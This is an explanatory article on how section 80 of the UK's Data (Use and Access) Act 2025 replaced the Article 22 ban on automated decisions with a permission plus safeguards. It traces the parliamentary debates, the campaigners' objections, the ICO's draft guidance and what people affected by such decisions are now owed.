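# How the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions

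## The old limit on automated decisions and the bills that replaced it

Section 80 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act) changed the rules on automated decision-making, which here means making a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person, such as the loss of a state benefit, or a similarly serious effect, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. Human involvement is meaningful only if someone really considers the case, so a decision still counts as automated if an official merely approves the computer's answer.

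These rules are part of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit and has since amended. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds in Article 6, to use personal data. Stricter rules protect special category data, which include ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the regulator on 30 September 2026.

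Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred automated decisions, with three exceptions. Section 80 of the 2025 Act replaced that bar with a general permission, subject to safeguards, and kept a narrower bar for special category data.

### How Article 22 worked

Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer made alone. Regulators treated this right as a ban that controllers had to obey whether or not anyone complained.

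Public Law Project, a legal charity that challenges unfair decisions by public bodies, lists the three exceptions in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. A controller could automate a significant decision if the person had given explicit consent, if a contract with the person required it, or if a law authorised it and contained suitable protections. The conditions were even stricter for special category data.

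Even where an exception applied, people could at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision, as delli Santi (2025) explained in *Briefing* for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group. Where a law authorised the decision, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 added a duty to notify the person, with time limits.

The bar also affected what organisations did before they made any decisions. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, a joint letter to MPs from campaigners and academics, Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a controller had a strong incentive to work out early whether its system would decide alone, and to document which exception it would use. A company that planned to rely on consent, for instance, had to build a way of asking for it.

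Article 22 applied only to decisions in which no human took a meaningful part. Its defenders admitted that this was a weakness, because meaningful involvement is a matter of degree. Public Law Project said that people end up in court over reviewers who do not understand the system, have no authority to overrule it or have too little time to look at the case. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that a credit score could itself amount to an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough.

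### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known test of Article 22 came from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers, some of them British, sued in Amsterdam because the companies controlled their data from the Netherlands. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 under the EU GDPR, whose Article 22 had almost the same wording as Britain's.

One case concerned drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbench peer, described it to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's copy of Hansard, the official record, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024*, 2024). Uber's staff had played some part in the dismissals, but the court found this "not … much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The dismissals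 therefore came under Article 22.

The court mainly ordered Uber and Ola to explain to the drivers how their systems had reached the decisions, because the GDPR attaches a duty of explanation to decisions that Article 22 covers. Such an explanation was valuable to drivers who had lost their work to a fraud score and did not know why. Marcus and colleagues say the rulings also dealt with automated pay-setting, deductions from pay and the performance profiles that determine who gets work, but their claim that the court found all of these practices unlawful is too strong.

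### From the 2021 consultation to Labour's bill

By the time the Amsterdam court ruled, the British government had been trying to loosen Article 22 for more than a year. Its consultation of September 2021, *Data: A New Direction*, raised the possibility of deleting the article. According to delli Santi, the ICO's response in October 2021 instead recommended extending Article 22 to decisions that are only partly automated. The government dropped the idea of deletion and began rewriting the article.

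Rewriting the limit took three bills. The Conservative government introduced the first, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version (the 2023–24 Bill) on 8 March 2023. These dates come from the *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against state surveillance. The group asked Parliament to revise the second version heavily or abandon it.

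MPs voted on the automated-decision clause on 29 November 2023. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data, gives the fullest short account in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023). Patrick Grady of the Scottish National Party (SNP) moved to remove the clause and lost by 37 votes to 279. No Labour MPs voted with him. They backed an amendment from their frontbencher Chris Bryant that would have extended the protections to partly automated decisions, which lost by 195 to 273. Labour argued that most of the world was making wholly automated decisions harder while Britain made them easier. The government replied that a partly automated decision already has meaningful human involvement and so needs no extra protection.

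The 2023–24 Bill was still in the Lords when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, so it lapsed. Labour won and published the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 23 October 2024, with the automated-decision rules in clause 80.

Labour changed little in that clause. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) says that clause 80 "mimics" the Conservative version, and the two match on the main points. Both turned a ban with exceptions into a permission with exceptions, and kept the ban only for decisions that use special category data. Both also let the Secretary of State decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement and as a significant decision.

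The larger differences were elsewhere in the bill, though one affected automated decisions. The Conservatives had wanted to let organisations refuse data rights requests that were "vexatious or excessive", a lower threshold than the existing "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Delli Santi noted that the lower threshold would have applied to rights over automated decisions as well as all the others, and welcomed Labour's choice to drop it. Labour also dropped plans to narrow the definition of personal data and remove several accountability duties.

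### The case for the change

Ministers gave clarity and growth as their two main reasons for the reforms. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who spoke for the government in the Lords, told peers in December 2024 that the reforms would "reduce barriers to the responsible use of automation" while making clear that organisations must provide stringent safeguards, as Parallel Parliament records. The government's memorandum on human rights, quoted by Big Brother Watch, described the aim more bluntly as "authorising ADM for all purposes" (ADM is automated decision-making). It justified any interference with privacy on the grounds of the country's economic well-being.

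Ministers put the bill's contribution to growth at £10 billion over ten years, according to Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*. That figure covers the whole bill, including NHS data formats, digital identity checks and better coordination of roadworks, so it does not measure what automated decisions would contribute.

techUK, the trade association for technology companies, supported clause 80 and made a more specific argument. Most automated decisions are low-risk, it said, and a risk-based law would let organisations use them more widely while people kept the right to human review of decisions such as mortgage reviews. It gave faster logins, personalised services and initial credit checks as low-risk examples. It also cited an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that its models for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save about £1.6 billion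 by 2030–31. The ICO had come round too: techUK quotes its view that the new approach "strikes a good balance".

These examples support the argument less than they seem to. Article 22 covered only significant decisions, so it never restricted faster logins. Credit checks are a better example, because refusing a loan is a significant decision and the SCHUFA ruling had brought credit scores under Article 22. On benefit fraud, Public Law Project observed that the department itself named human involvement as a key safeguard in its use of these tools. If that involvement is meaningful, the savings did not depend on lifting the ban. The stronger argument for reform is probably that the three narrow exceptions left some useful automation without a legal route, but neither ministers nor techUK quantified how much.

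Delli Santi replied to the clarity argument that the new articles contained no safeguard that Article 22 lacked, and that the clause therefore only took protection away. Ministers had also told Open Rights Group that people could still opt out by using their general right under Article 21 to object to the use of their data. That right is weaker because an organisation can override the objection on grounds of its own interests.

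### What the four groups asked Parliament to do

Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group, Public Law Project and the human rights organisation Liberty come up repeatedly in the debates as opponents of clause 80, but they did not all ask for the same thing.

Big Brother Watch asked MPs to reject clause 80 entirely, including its provisions for police and intelligence services. It also opposed clause 70, which created the "recognised legitimate interest", a new lawful basis that lets a controller process data for listed purposes, such as crime prevention, without weighing those purposes against the person's interests. In the bill's human rights memorandum, the government accepted that more automated decisions could lead to discrimination, but said that private organisations would make most of them, so they would generally not raise issues under the European Convention on Human Rights. Big Brother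 Watch called this "dangerously negligent". That seems harsh, since the memorandum was meant to answer a narrow legal question, but the admission about discrimination matters regardless.

Open Rights Group's delli Santi went further, urging MPs to drop the clause and then extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, an extension the ICO had recommended in 2021.

Public Law Project's first recommendation to MPs was to apply the remaining restriction to all significant decisions, whatever data they use, which would have restored the old bar in substance. It also wanted explicit time limits, personal notices for those affected, and a minimum standard for human reviewers that ministers could not alter by regulation. It asked Parliament to remove the power to redefine a significant decision, and to legally require public bodies to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the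 government's scheme for publishing details of the algorithms it uses. The charity complained that ministers kept describing the change as a clarification. It was right, because although putting the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute was a clarification, lifting the ban for most decisions was a separate and much bigger change.

The evidence of Liberty's position comes from others. Big Brother Watch lists it, alongside Public Law Project and Open Rights Group, among the supporters of removing clause 80 during the Lords stages, and Lord Clement-Jones named it in the Lords as an opponent of the change. The other three groups signed the joint letter to MPs, but Liberty did not.

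### What happened to the amendments

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, led the resistance in the Lords. Peers debated clause 80 in committee on 16 December 2024 and again at report stage on 21 January 2025 (transcript at Parallel Parliament, 2025). The table gives the main amendments, with the two Commons votes of 2023 for comparison.

| Date | Amendment and sponsor | What it would have done | Result |
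|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | 224, Grady (SNP) | Remove the clause from the 2023–24 Bill | Lost, 37–279 |
| 29 November 2023 | 5, Bryant (Labour) | Protect people from partly automated decisions too | Lost, 195–273 |
| 16 December 2024 | 110, Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Require a competent, trained reviewer with authority to alter the decision | Withdrawn |
| 16 December 2024 | 112, Clement-Jones and Knight (Labour) | Prohibit automated decisions that breach the Equality Act | Not moved |
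| 16 December 2024 | 114, Clement-Jones | Cover "predominantly" automated decisions | Not moved |
| 16 December 2024 | 114A and 115A, Camrose (Conservative) | Remove ministers' powers to redefine the key terms | Not moved |
| 21 January 2025 | 26, Camrose | Add five principles for AI | Lost, 79–112 |
| 21 January 2025 | 33, Clement-Jones | Remove clause 80 | Withdrawn |
| 21 January 2025 | 34, Clement-Jones | Make public bodies publish details of their systems | Not moved |
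| 21 January 2025 | 36, Clement-Jones | Require ministers to define meaningful human involvement, or explain why not, within six months | Not moved |

Both sides had changed position on several of these proposals since the election. Baroness Jones had earlier proposed the text of Amendments 110 and 112 as changes to the Conservative bill. Now a minister, she told the committee that they were unnecessary, because the ICO's guidance already required active human involvement and controllers already had to obey the Equality Act. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, teased her about the reversal. Viscount Camrose had been a minister in the Conservative government that wrote the powers to redefine key terms, but in opposition he proposed deleting them.

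Labour gave the same reply on partly automated decisions that the Conservatives had given Bryant a year earlier. Baroness Jones said such decisions "will already include meaningful human involvement". Clement-Jones did not accept this, because the bill did not fully define "meaningful human involvement".

Peers voted only once on clause 80 at report stage, on an amendment from Camrose that did not concern the ban. It would have required any AI that makes automated decisions to have due regard to safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, principles from a white paper of the previous government. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, answered that a second set of principles beside those of data protection law would cause confusion. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists 70 Conservatives among the 79 supporters and 109 Labour peers among the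 112 opponents. No Liberal Democrat voted, and Clement-Jones had told the House he was baffled by the amendment. The peers who most disliked clause 80 never forced a vote on removing it.

Clement-Jones proposed removing clause 80 to get assurances from the minister, Vallance, who gave them. Vallance said the government would make regulations requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and would treat this as an early priority once the bill became law. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations, and the code would include guidance on protecting children. Vallance would not say what else the code would contain, because he said the regulator needed time to form its own view. Clement-Jones accepted these assurances and withdrew his amendment, though he still called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill".

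Campaigners wanted more than a code. Marcus and colleagues wrote in the joint letter to MPs that a code can set out how controllers should follow the law, but cannot give people back the choice of whether a computer decides about them.

In the Commons the minister for data protection was now Chris Bryant, who had moved the 2023 amendment on partly automated decisions. Three MPs raised clause 80 at second reading on 12 February 2025. According to Public Law Project, the minister pointed in reply to the new words on meaningful human involvement and did not address the loss of the ban. The committee stage began on 4 March (Kennedys, *The Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025), and the bill returned to the full House for debate on 7 May (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The long dispute that followed between the two Houses was about copyright and AI training. The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June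 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

### The EU's adequacy decision

Opponents also raised concerns about trade. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to an outside country if the European Commission has found that the country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission made such an "adequacy" finding for the UK in 2021, and it was due to expire in June 2025. Marcus and colleagues warned that weaker rights over automated decisions could put its renewal at risk, and that healthcare across the Irish border would be among the things to suffer. delli Santi estimated that losing adequacy would cost between £1 billion and £1.6 billion, with at least £10,000 in compliance costs for small businesses.

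At report stage Clement-Jones moved an amendment that would have required ministers to assess the risk before the EU's review. Camrose agreed that losing adequacy completely would be close to catastrophic for many businesses, but he opposed the amendment because a published assessment might reveal Britain's position. Vallance told peers that the government had considered every measure with the review in mind when it designed the bill, as Parallel Parliament records.

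The Commission first extended its 2021 decisions by six months to give itself time to examine the finished Act. On 19 December 2025 it renewed them until 27 December 2031. The UK therefore kept its adequacy status after the Commission had reviewed the new rules on automated decisions. The renewal does not rule out a challenge before the Court of Justice, the danger delli Santi had stressed. The court has twice struck down the Commission's arrangements for data transfers to the United States.

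## Which decisions may now be made without a human

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A controller that wants to automate a decision now has to ask whether the decision is significant, whether a person will be meaningfully involved, whether the decision will use special category data, and which lawful basis to rely on.

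The ICO published draft guidance on these questions on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). Its *Technology* page gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The guidance will inform the promised statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until the final version is published, the draft is the best indication of how the regulator will read the law, though the courts do not have to follow it.

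### Is it a significant decision?

The threshold for significance has not changed. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO gives benefit refusals, visa refusals, tax demands and fines as examples of legal effects. To judge whether another effect is as serious, it looks at the consequences for a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, reputation or choices. A film recommendation is unlikely to qualify, but a children's game that profiles players and offers personalised rewards to keep them playing probably does. If a controller cannot reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

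The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO reads it broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights, but excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. For example, a till that accepts only certain payment cards is applying the shop's rule, so it doesn't make a decision. A lettings platform does make one if it turns someone away after weighing their rental history, payment record and behaviour.

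The ICO's draft does not settle where a simple rule ends and an evaluation begins. If a lender automatically refuses everyone who earns less than £15,000, the lender might argue, on the ICO's reading, that a human made that decision when setting the threshold, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Yet in *What is ADM?* (2026) the ICO also tells controllers that a system can come within the rules without any complex algorithm.

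### Did a human take a meaningful part?

Under Article 22A, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define the phrase, but it requires controllers to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability, health or performance at work. The ICO says it is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result.

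The draft lists what the reviewer should do and be able to do:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. If a bank lets software set credit limits and looks at a case only when a customer complains, it is therefore making automated decisions. The people who designed the software do not count as reviewers, and neither does a clerk who only types in the data. But if a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the records before issuing a warning, the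 manager has made the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell which step is the decision. SCHUFA supplied credit scores and a lender decided on the loans, so SCHUFA could say it only supplied information. Public Law Project stresses that the court focused on how heavily the lender relied on the score in practice. British courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The new wording on profiling supports the same approach, though. A loan officer who rejects every applicant below a certain score without looking further seems to contribute nothing to the decision.

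In the draft impact assessment that accompanies its guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that many organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO's study of recruitment found that many employers described their tools as "decision-support" when the tools were in practice making the decisions.

### The two remaining bars

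Article 22B still bars automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data. In *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the ICO confirms that the bar applies even if the decision uses only a small amount of such data. A controller may make such a decision with the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or required or authorised by law, and the controller must also meet one of 23 "substantial public interest" conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018.

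The ICO reads "authorised by law" broadly. No statute has to mention automation, and a general statutory or common law power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. Public bodies have many such powers, so for them the public interest condition is likely to be the main constraint. In the ICO's example, a financial firm searches bank records and social media for fraud and sometimes finds data on health or union membership. The firm could probably rely on its legal duty to prevent crime, together with the public interest condition for detecting unlawful acts.

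Under the other bar, a controller may not automate a significant decision if it relies even partly on recognised legitimate interest, the new lawful basis that needs no balancing exercise, to make it. This applies even if the person consents. Big Brother Watch sees the bar as a tacit admission that the new basis carries more risk.

This bar is easy to avoid because a controller can often use the ordinary "legitimate interests" basis, carry out the balancing exercise and then automate the decision. But it does limit one danger raised by Big Brother Watch, which feared that a future minister might add "workplace productivity" to the list of recognised interests. Employers could then monitor staff without a balancing exercise, but they could not rely on that recognised interest to let software dismiss staff.

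### A refused loan under the old and new rules

Suppose a lender's system refuses someone a loan based on their income and postcode, and nobody at the lender looks at the application. The refusal is a significant decision, and the ICO lists the automatic refusal of online credit among its examples. The old Article 22 banned such decisions by default, so the lender would probably have argued that automation was necessary for entering into the loan contract, or asked the applicant for explicit consent.

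The lender now needs neither argument. Because income and postcode are ordinary data, it can rely on a lawful basis such as legitimate interests and automate the refusal, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The applicant may well get the same answer from the same software as before, but the lender has less to justify.

If the system also uses the applicant's medical history, the lender faces a new bar about as strict as the old one. Consent is hard to rely on, because Article 22B requires the decision to be based "entirely" on data that the person has explicitly agreed to the lender using. On that wording, the applicant would have to agree to the use of income and postcode as well as medical history. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing it means losing the loan. If the lender relies on the contract instead, it also needs a substantial public interest,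 and ordinary commercial lending does not obviously serve one.

| How the lender decides | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, using income and postcode | Lender needed explicit consent, contractual necessity or legal authority | Lender needs an ordinary lawful basis and the safeguards |
| Computer alone, using health data too | Lender needed one of those exceptions, plus explicit consent for the health data or a substantial public interest | Lender needs explicit consent for all the data, or contractual necessity or legal authority plus a substantial public interest |
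| Computer alone, relying on a recognised legitimate interest | This lawful basis did not exist | Lender may not do this |
| Loan officer who really considers the case | Article 22 did not apply | Articles 22B and 22C do not apply |

The lender could also end up with health data without asking for any, for example if its software reads bank statements and infers illness from frequent pharmacy payments. According to the ICO, an inference counts as special category data if the controller intends to make it, or intends to treat people differently because of it. This applies even if the inference is wrong or the controller is unsure of it.

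### When ordinary data stand in for protected traits

Campaigners object to Article 22B mainly because that test of intention leaves a gap. A lender that uses postcodes to guess applicants' ethnicity is using special category data. If its software only finds a higher default rate in certain postcodes, the postcodes remain ordinary data, even if most of the applicants it rejects belong to one ethnic group. Big Brother Watch gave postcodes as a stand-in for race, and names and occupations as stand-ins for sex. It also cited a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, that systems could judge people by their inferred emotions or regional accents.

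The government acknowledged in its impact assessment, as quoted by Big Brother Watch, that automated decisions were more likely to discriminate against people because of "race, gender, and age", since historical data contain biases. In response, it said the bill would keep the existing limits on special category data.

Public Law Project replied that this would not work, because other data can act as proxies for special category data and because special category data do not cover every characteristic that equality law protects. The second objection is especially damaging because, of the three traits the assessment named, only race is special category data. A system can therefore use someone's sex or age directly without triggering Article 22B.

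The Equality Act still prohibits discrimination, including indirect discrimination through proxies. But this discrimination usually shows up only across many decisions, and a refused applicant sees only their own. A human reviewer who sees a single file has much the same problem, so the old law didn't reliably protect against proxies either, though it did make the lender justify automation before starting.

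The campaigners cited three cases of harm from automated systems to argue for keeping Article 22. All three are worrying, but some are stronger evidence than others.

When the pandemic stopped A-level exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that adjusted grades to fit each school's past results. Public Law Project says it marked down disadvantaged pupils without using any sensitive data. In its equality assessment of the 2023–24 Bill, quoted by Big Brother Watch, the government conceded that differences between schools "inevitably led to outcomes being different based on their protected characteristics". The algorithm produced the grades, using teachers' rankings of their pupils as an input. Ofqual could have presented those rankings as human involvement, but by the standards of the ICO's draft this still looks like an automated decision, and a grade is clearly significant.

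Article 22 therefore probably applied, but it did not prevent the scandal. Ofqual could have argued that its statutory powers authorised the method, which would have left pupils with a right to have their results reconsidered. Public protest made the government abandon the algorithm.

The Dutch system SyRI combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. Public Law Project says that it used data such as water bills and sent officials to the homes of innocent migrants. Humans investigated the people it flagged, so Article 22 would have applied only if the flag itself was a significant decision. That is arguable under the reasoning in SCHUFA but far from certain. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 on the basis of the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

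Big Brother Watch cites a *Guardian* report that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for investigation over housing benefit. If officials then examined each claim before changing any payments, the old Article 22 would probably not have applied, as it would have if the algorithm had stopped payments on its own.

Only the A-level case, then, is likely to have fallen under Article 22. The other two better support extending protection to partly automated decisions, a change that Open Rights Group wanted and both Conservative and Labour ministers rejected.

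### Ministers' power to move the line

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State change which decisions these rules cover without a new Act. Under paragraph 1, regulations can declare that in certain cases there "is, or is not" meaningful human involvement. Under paragraph 2, they can also declare whether a type of decision has a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but Big Brother Watch points out that the Commons last rejected regulations under this procedure in 1978.

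The government defended the powers by saying that technology and public expectations change. Its explanatory notes, as quoted by Big Brother Watch, describe the powers as a way to "provide legal clarity" about when the safeguards apply. Big Brother Watch replied that governments provide clarity by making laws, and that interpreting those laws is the courts' job.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025) warned more specifically that a minister could waive the requirement for a human where people cannot practicably influence a new technology, or where their involvement makes it perform worse. The second possibility is realistic, because a study cited by the institute found that adding a human reviewer made people more willing to accept automated decisions but generally made the decisions less accurate.

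Public Law Project worried that ministers could declare an interim decision not to be significant. Its example was the Department for Work and Pensions automatically suspending someone's Universal Credit because a computer predicted fraud. But the power over significance covers only "similarly significant" effects, and suspending a benefit arguably has a legal effect, which ministers cannot redefine. They could still reach the same result under paragraph 1 by declaring that a minor human step counts as meaningful involvement.

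To prevent this, Public Law Project proposed a minimum standard for reviewers. It would have required them to have the necessary competence and training, the authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data. The wording was Labour's own, from Baroness Jones's Amendment 40 to the 2023–24 Bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a shorter version, which would have required the competence and authority "to understand and alter the decision".

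She later claimed, as a minister, that guidance was enough. The draft of March 2026 largely supports that claim, since its criteria cover nearly everything in her old amendment. But regulations would override guidance, and a statutory minimum was meant to protect against them. The draft chapter explaining both terms cites no regulations under Article 22D and relies on the ICO's own criteria, which suggests that ministers had not used either power by then.

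### AI advice that an official signs off

Much official use of AI falls outside these rules because the computer only makes a recommendation. Article 22C does not apply if an official really considers the case, even if the AI's advice strongly influenced the result, so the person affected has no right under that article to be told about the decision or to contest it. The decision still counts as automated if the official merely signs the recommendation.

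Public law may fill part of the gap. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI have a duty to find out whether it is reliable. The duty to inquire comes from a 1970s dispute in which a newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation. Lord Diplock found that the education secretary had not taken reasonable steps to learn whether it could.

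Huq argues that an official who substantially relies on an AI recommendation should likewise check that the system is reliable and suited to the task, as well as checking the facts of the case. How much checking is reasonable would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

The duty to inquire is hard to enforce. In a 2014 case over the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that public bodies mainly decide for themselves how much to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official depends on a system, the more irrational it is not to know whether it works.

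Even if the courts accept this argument, it will help only people dealing with public bodies. A bank employee who considers an application and then follows the software's recommendation owes the applicant no such duty.

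## What the person affected is owed

When a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives that person four safeguards. The controller must give them information about the decision and let them make representations (put their side of the case), obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 describes each safeguard in only a line or two, so much depends on how the regulator fills in the detail and whether people find out enough to use their rights.

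### How the safeguards have changed

Before February 2026, the safeguards depended on which exception to the ban the controller used. If it relied on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) gave the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

If the controller relied on a law, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applied instead. The controller had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that a computer alone had made the decision. The person then had a month to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or make a new one with human involvement.

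Schedule 6 to the 2025 Act repealed section 14, and Article 22C now covers every automated decision under the UK GDPR.

| | Article 22(3) (consent or contract) | Section 14 (authorised by law) | Article 22C (all automated decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the person about the decision | Not mentioned | Written notice as soon as reasonably practicable | Information about the decision, with no time stated |
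| Personal explanation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hearing the person's side | Yes | Controller had to consider what the person sent | Yes |
| Human intervention | Yes | Person could ask for a decision not made by computer alone | Yes |
| Contesting the decision | Yes | Yes, within a month of the notice | Yes, with no time limit for the person |
| Controller's reply | One month, or three if complex | One month, or three if complex | One month, or three if complex |

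People gained an explicit right to information about the decision, which Article 22(3) did not mention, but lost section 14's requirements for written notice and for when it had to be given. The government's spokesperson in the Lords, Baroness Jones, had promised that Article 22C would set out the existing safeguards "much more clearly", but Public Law Project pointed out that it was less clear about notice than the section it replaced. The charity feared that organisations would publish generic text in an obscure online privacy notice instead of writing to people when it mattered. It also wanted the law to require a personal explanation of how and why the controller reached the decision.

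The one-month deadline for replies still applies because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extends the UK GDPR's general time limits to requests under the new articles. But the month starts only when the person makes a request, and Article 22C sets no deadline for telling them about a decision they could challenge.

The regulator's draft guidance partly meets both complaints. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), controllers "must" concisely explain the reasons for the decision about the specific person, and cannot just repeat their privacy notice. They "should" explain how to challenge the decision when they announce it. ICO guidance uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for what the regulator expects in practice. On the ICO's reading, the law therefore requires a personal explanation, but the timing of the advice on how to challenge is less firm. A court could read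 the law's phrase "information about decisions" more narrowly.

### A rejected job applicant

The ICO's *Key findings* from its recruitment study give the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes a personality test. Suppose the software rejects an applicant for a low score and no recruiter looks at the case.

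The company should have told the applicant about its use of automated decisions when it collected the application. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) lists this as the first of three points at which controllers must provide information. The others are when someone asks for a copy of their data and when the controller makes automated decisions. At the first point, the company need only give a general account of the system's logic and likely consequences.

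After the rejection, the company owes the applicant a more specific explanation. It should say which factors counted, whether it used profiling and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. For example, it might explain that the applicant scored below the cut-off for persistence because they left two tasks unfinished. A standard rejection email that omits these details would not be enough.

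The applicant can now make representations, for example that the test froze halfway through. They can also ask for human intervention, which means a recruiter must review the decision and be able to change it. The ICO expects much the same of this recruiter as of someone meaningfully involved in the original decision, and also expects them to consider the applicant's new evidence. Spot checks do not satisfy this safeguard, because the applicant must be able to start the review.

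It is less clear what the right to contest adds. The ICO requires a process for challenging or appealing the decision, but says it need not be complicated and accepts that people may use all three rights at once. Article 22C does not require a second, independent reviewer, so the same recruiter could probably handle the whole challenge.

Time is a bigger problem for this applicant. The company has a month to act on the request, plus two more if the case is complex, and by then it may have filled all 100 jobs. Article 22C doesn't require it to keep one open. But the ICO tells controllers to consider whether people can still reverse the effects of a decision in time, which suggests that recruiters should respond before the legal deadline.

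Some rejected applicants get none of this. Employers often begin with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO treats these questions as fixed rules, not decisions.

### Adding safeguards, and fines for breach

Article 22D(3) lets the Secretary of State strengthen the safeguards by regulation. Ministers can add new safeguards, specify how and when controllers must carry out the existing ones, and declare that a particular measure is not enough. They could, for example, require a personal explanation with every rejection, or say that linking to a privacy notice does not count as informing people. Either step would meet Public Law Project's complaints without a new Act.

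Article 22D(4) prevents these regulations from amending Article 22C, so ministers cannot use this power to delete any of the four safeguards. Marcus and colleagues warned in their joint letter to MPs that ministers could remove the safeguards "at will", but they were referring to the separate powers over definitions, which could take a whole type of decision outside Article 22C.

A controller that breaches Article 22B or 22C can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. This is the higher of the UK GDPR's two maximum fines, and the same maximum applied to breaches of the old Article 22. The regulator can also issue an enforcement notice ordering the controller to comply.

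### Who has to prevent unfair decisions

The joint letter's main objection was that controllers would no longer have to find an exception before automating a decision. Marcus and colleagues argued that this puts "all the effort of preventing unlawful or unfair decision-making" on the people affected, who have to scrutinise systems they cannot see or control. Lord Clement-Jones likewise complained in the Lords that companies would no longer have to show why automation was permissible (debate at Parallel Parliament).

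The letter gave several reasons to doubt that individuals could do this work. A legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that people rarely received enough information to challenge a decision. Without a personal explanation, an applicant cannot tell whether a rejection was discriminatory, let alone prove it. Human reviewers may not help much either, since a 2022 study found that people who supervise such systems feel less control and responsibility. Because the bill did not define effective safeguards or make controllers document them, a company could put off designing them until the system was already making decisions about people.

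The *Introduction* to the ICO's recruitment study describes the same change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The regulator thinks organisations can use automation responsibly if people know about it and can get a decision corrected. Another chapter, *Meaningful human involvement*, tells employers that they may either involve a human properly or automate fully and provide the safeguards. In *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the law firm Slaughter and May warned businesses not to relax, because they would still need significant analysis, documentation and rigorous processes.

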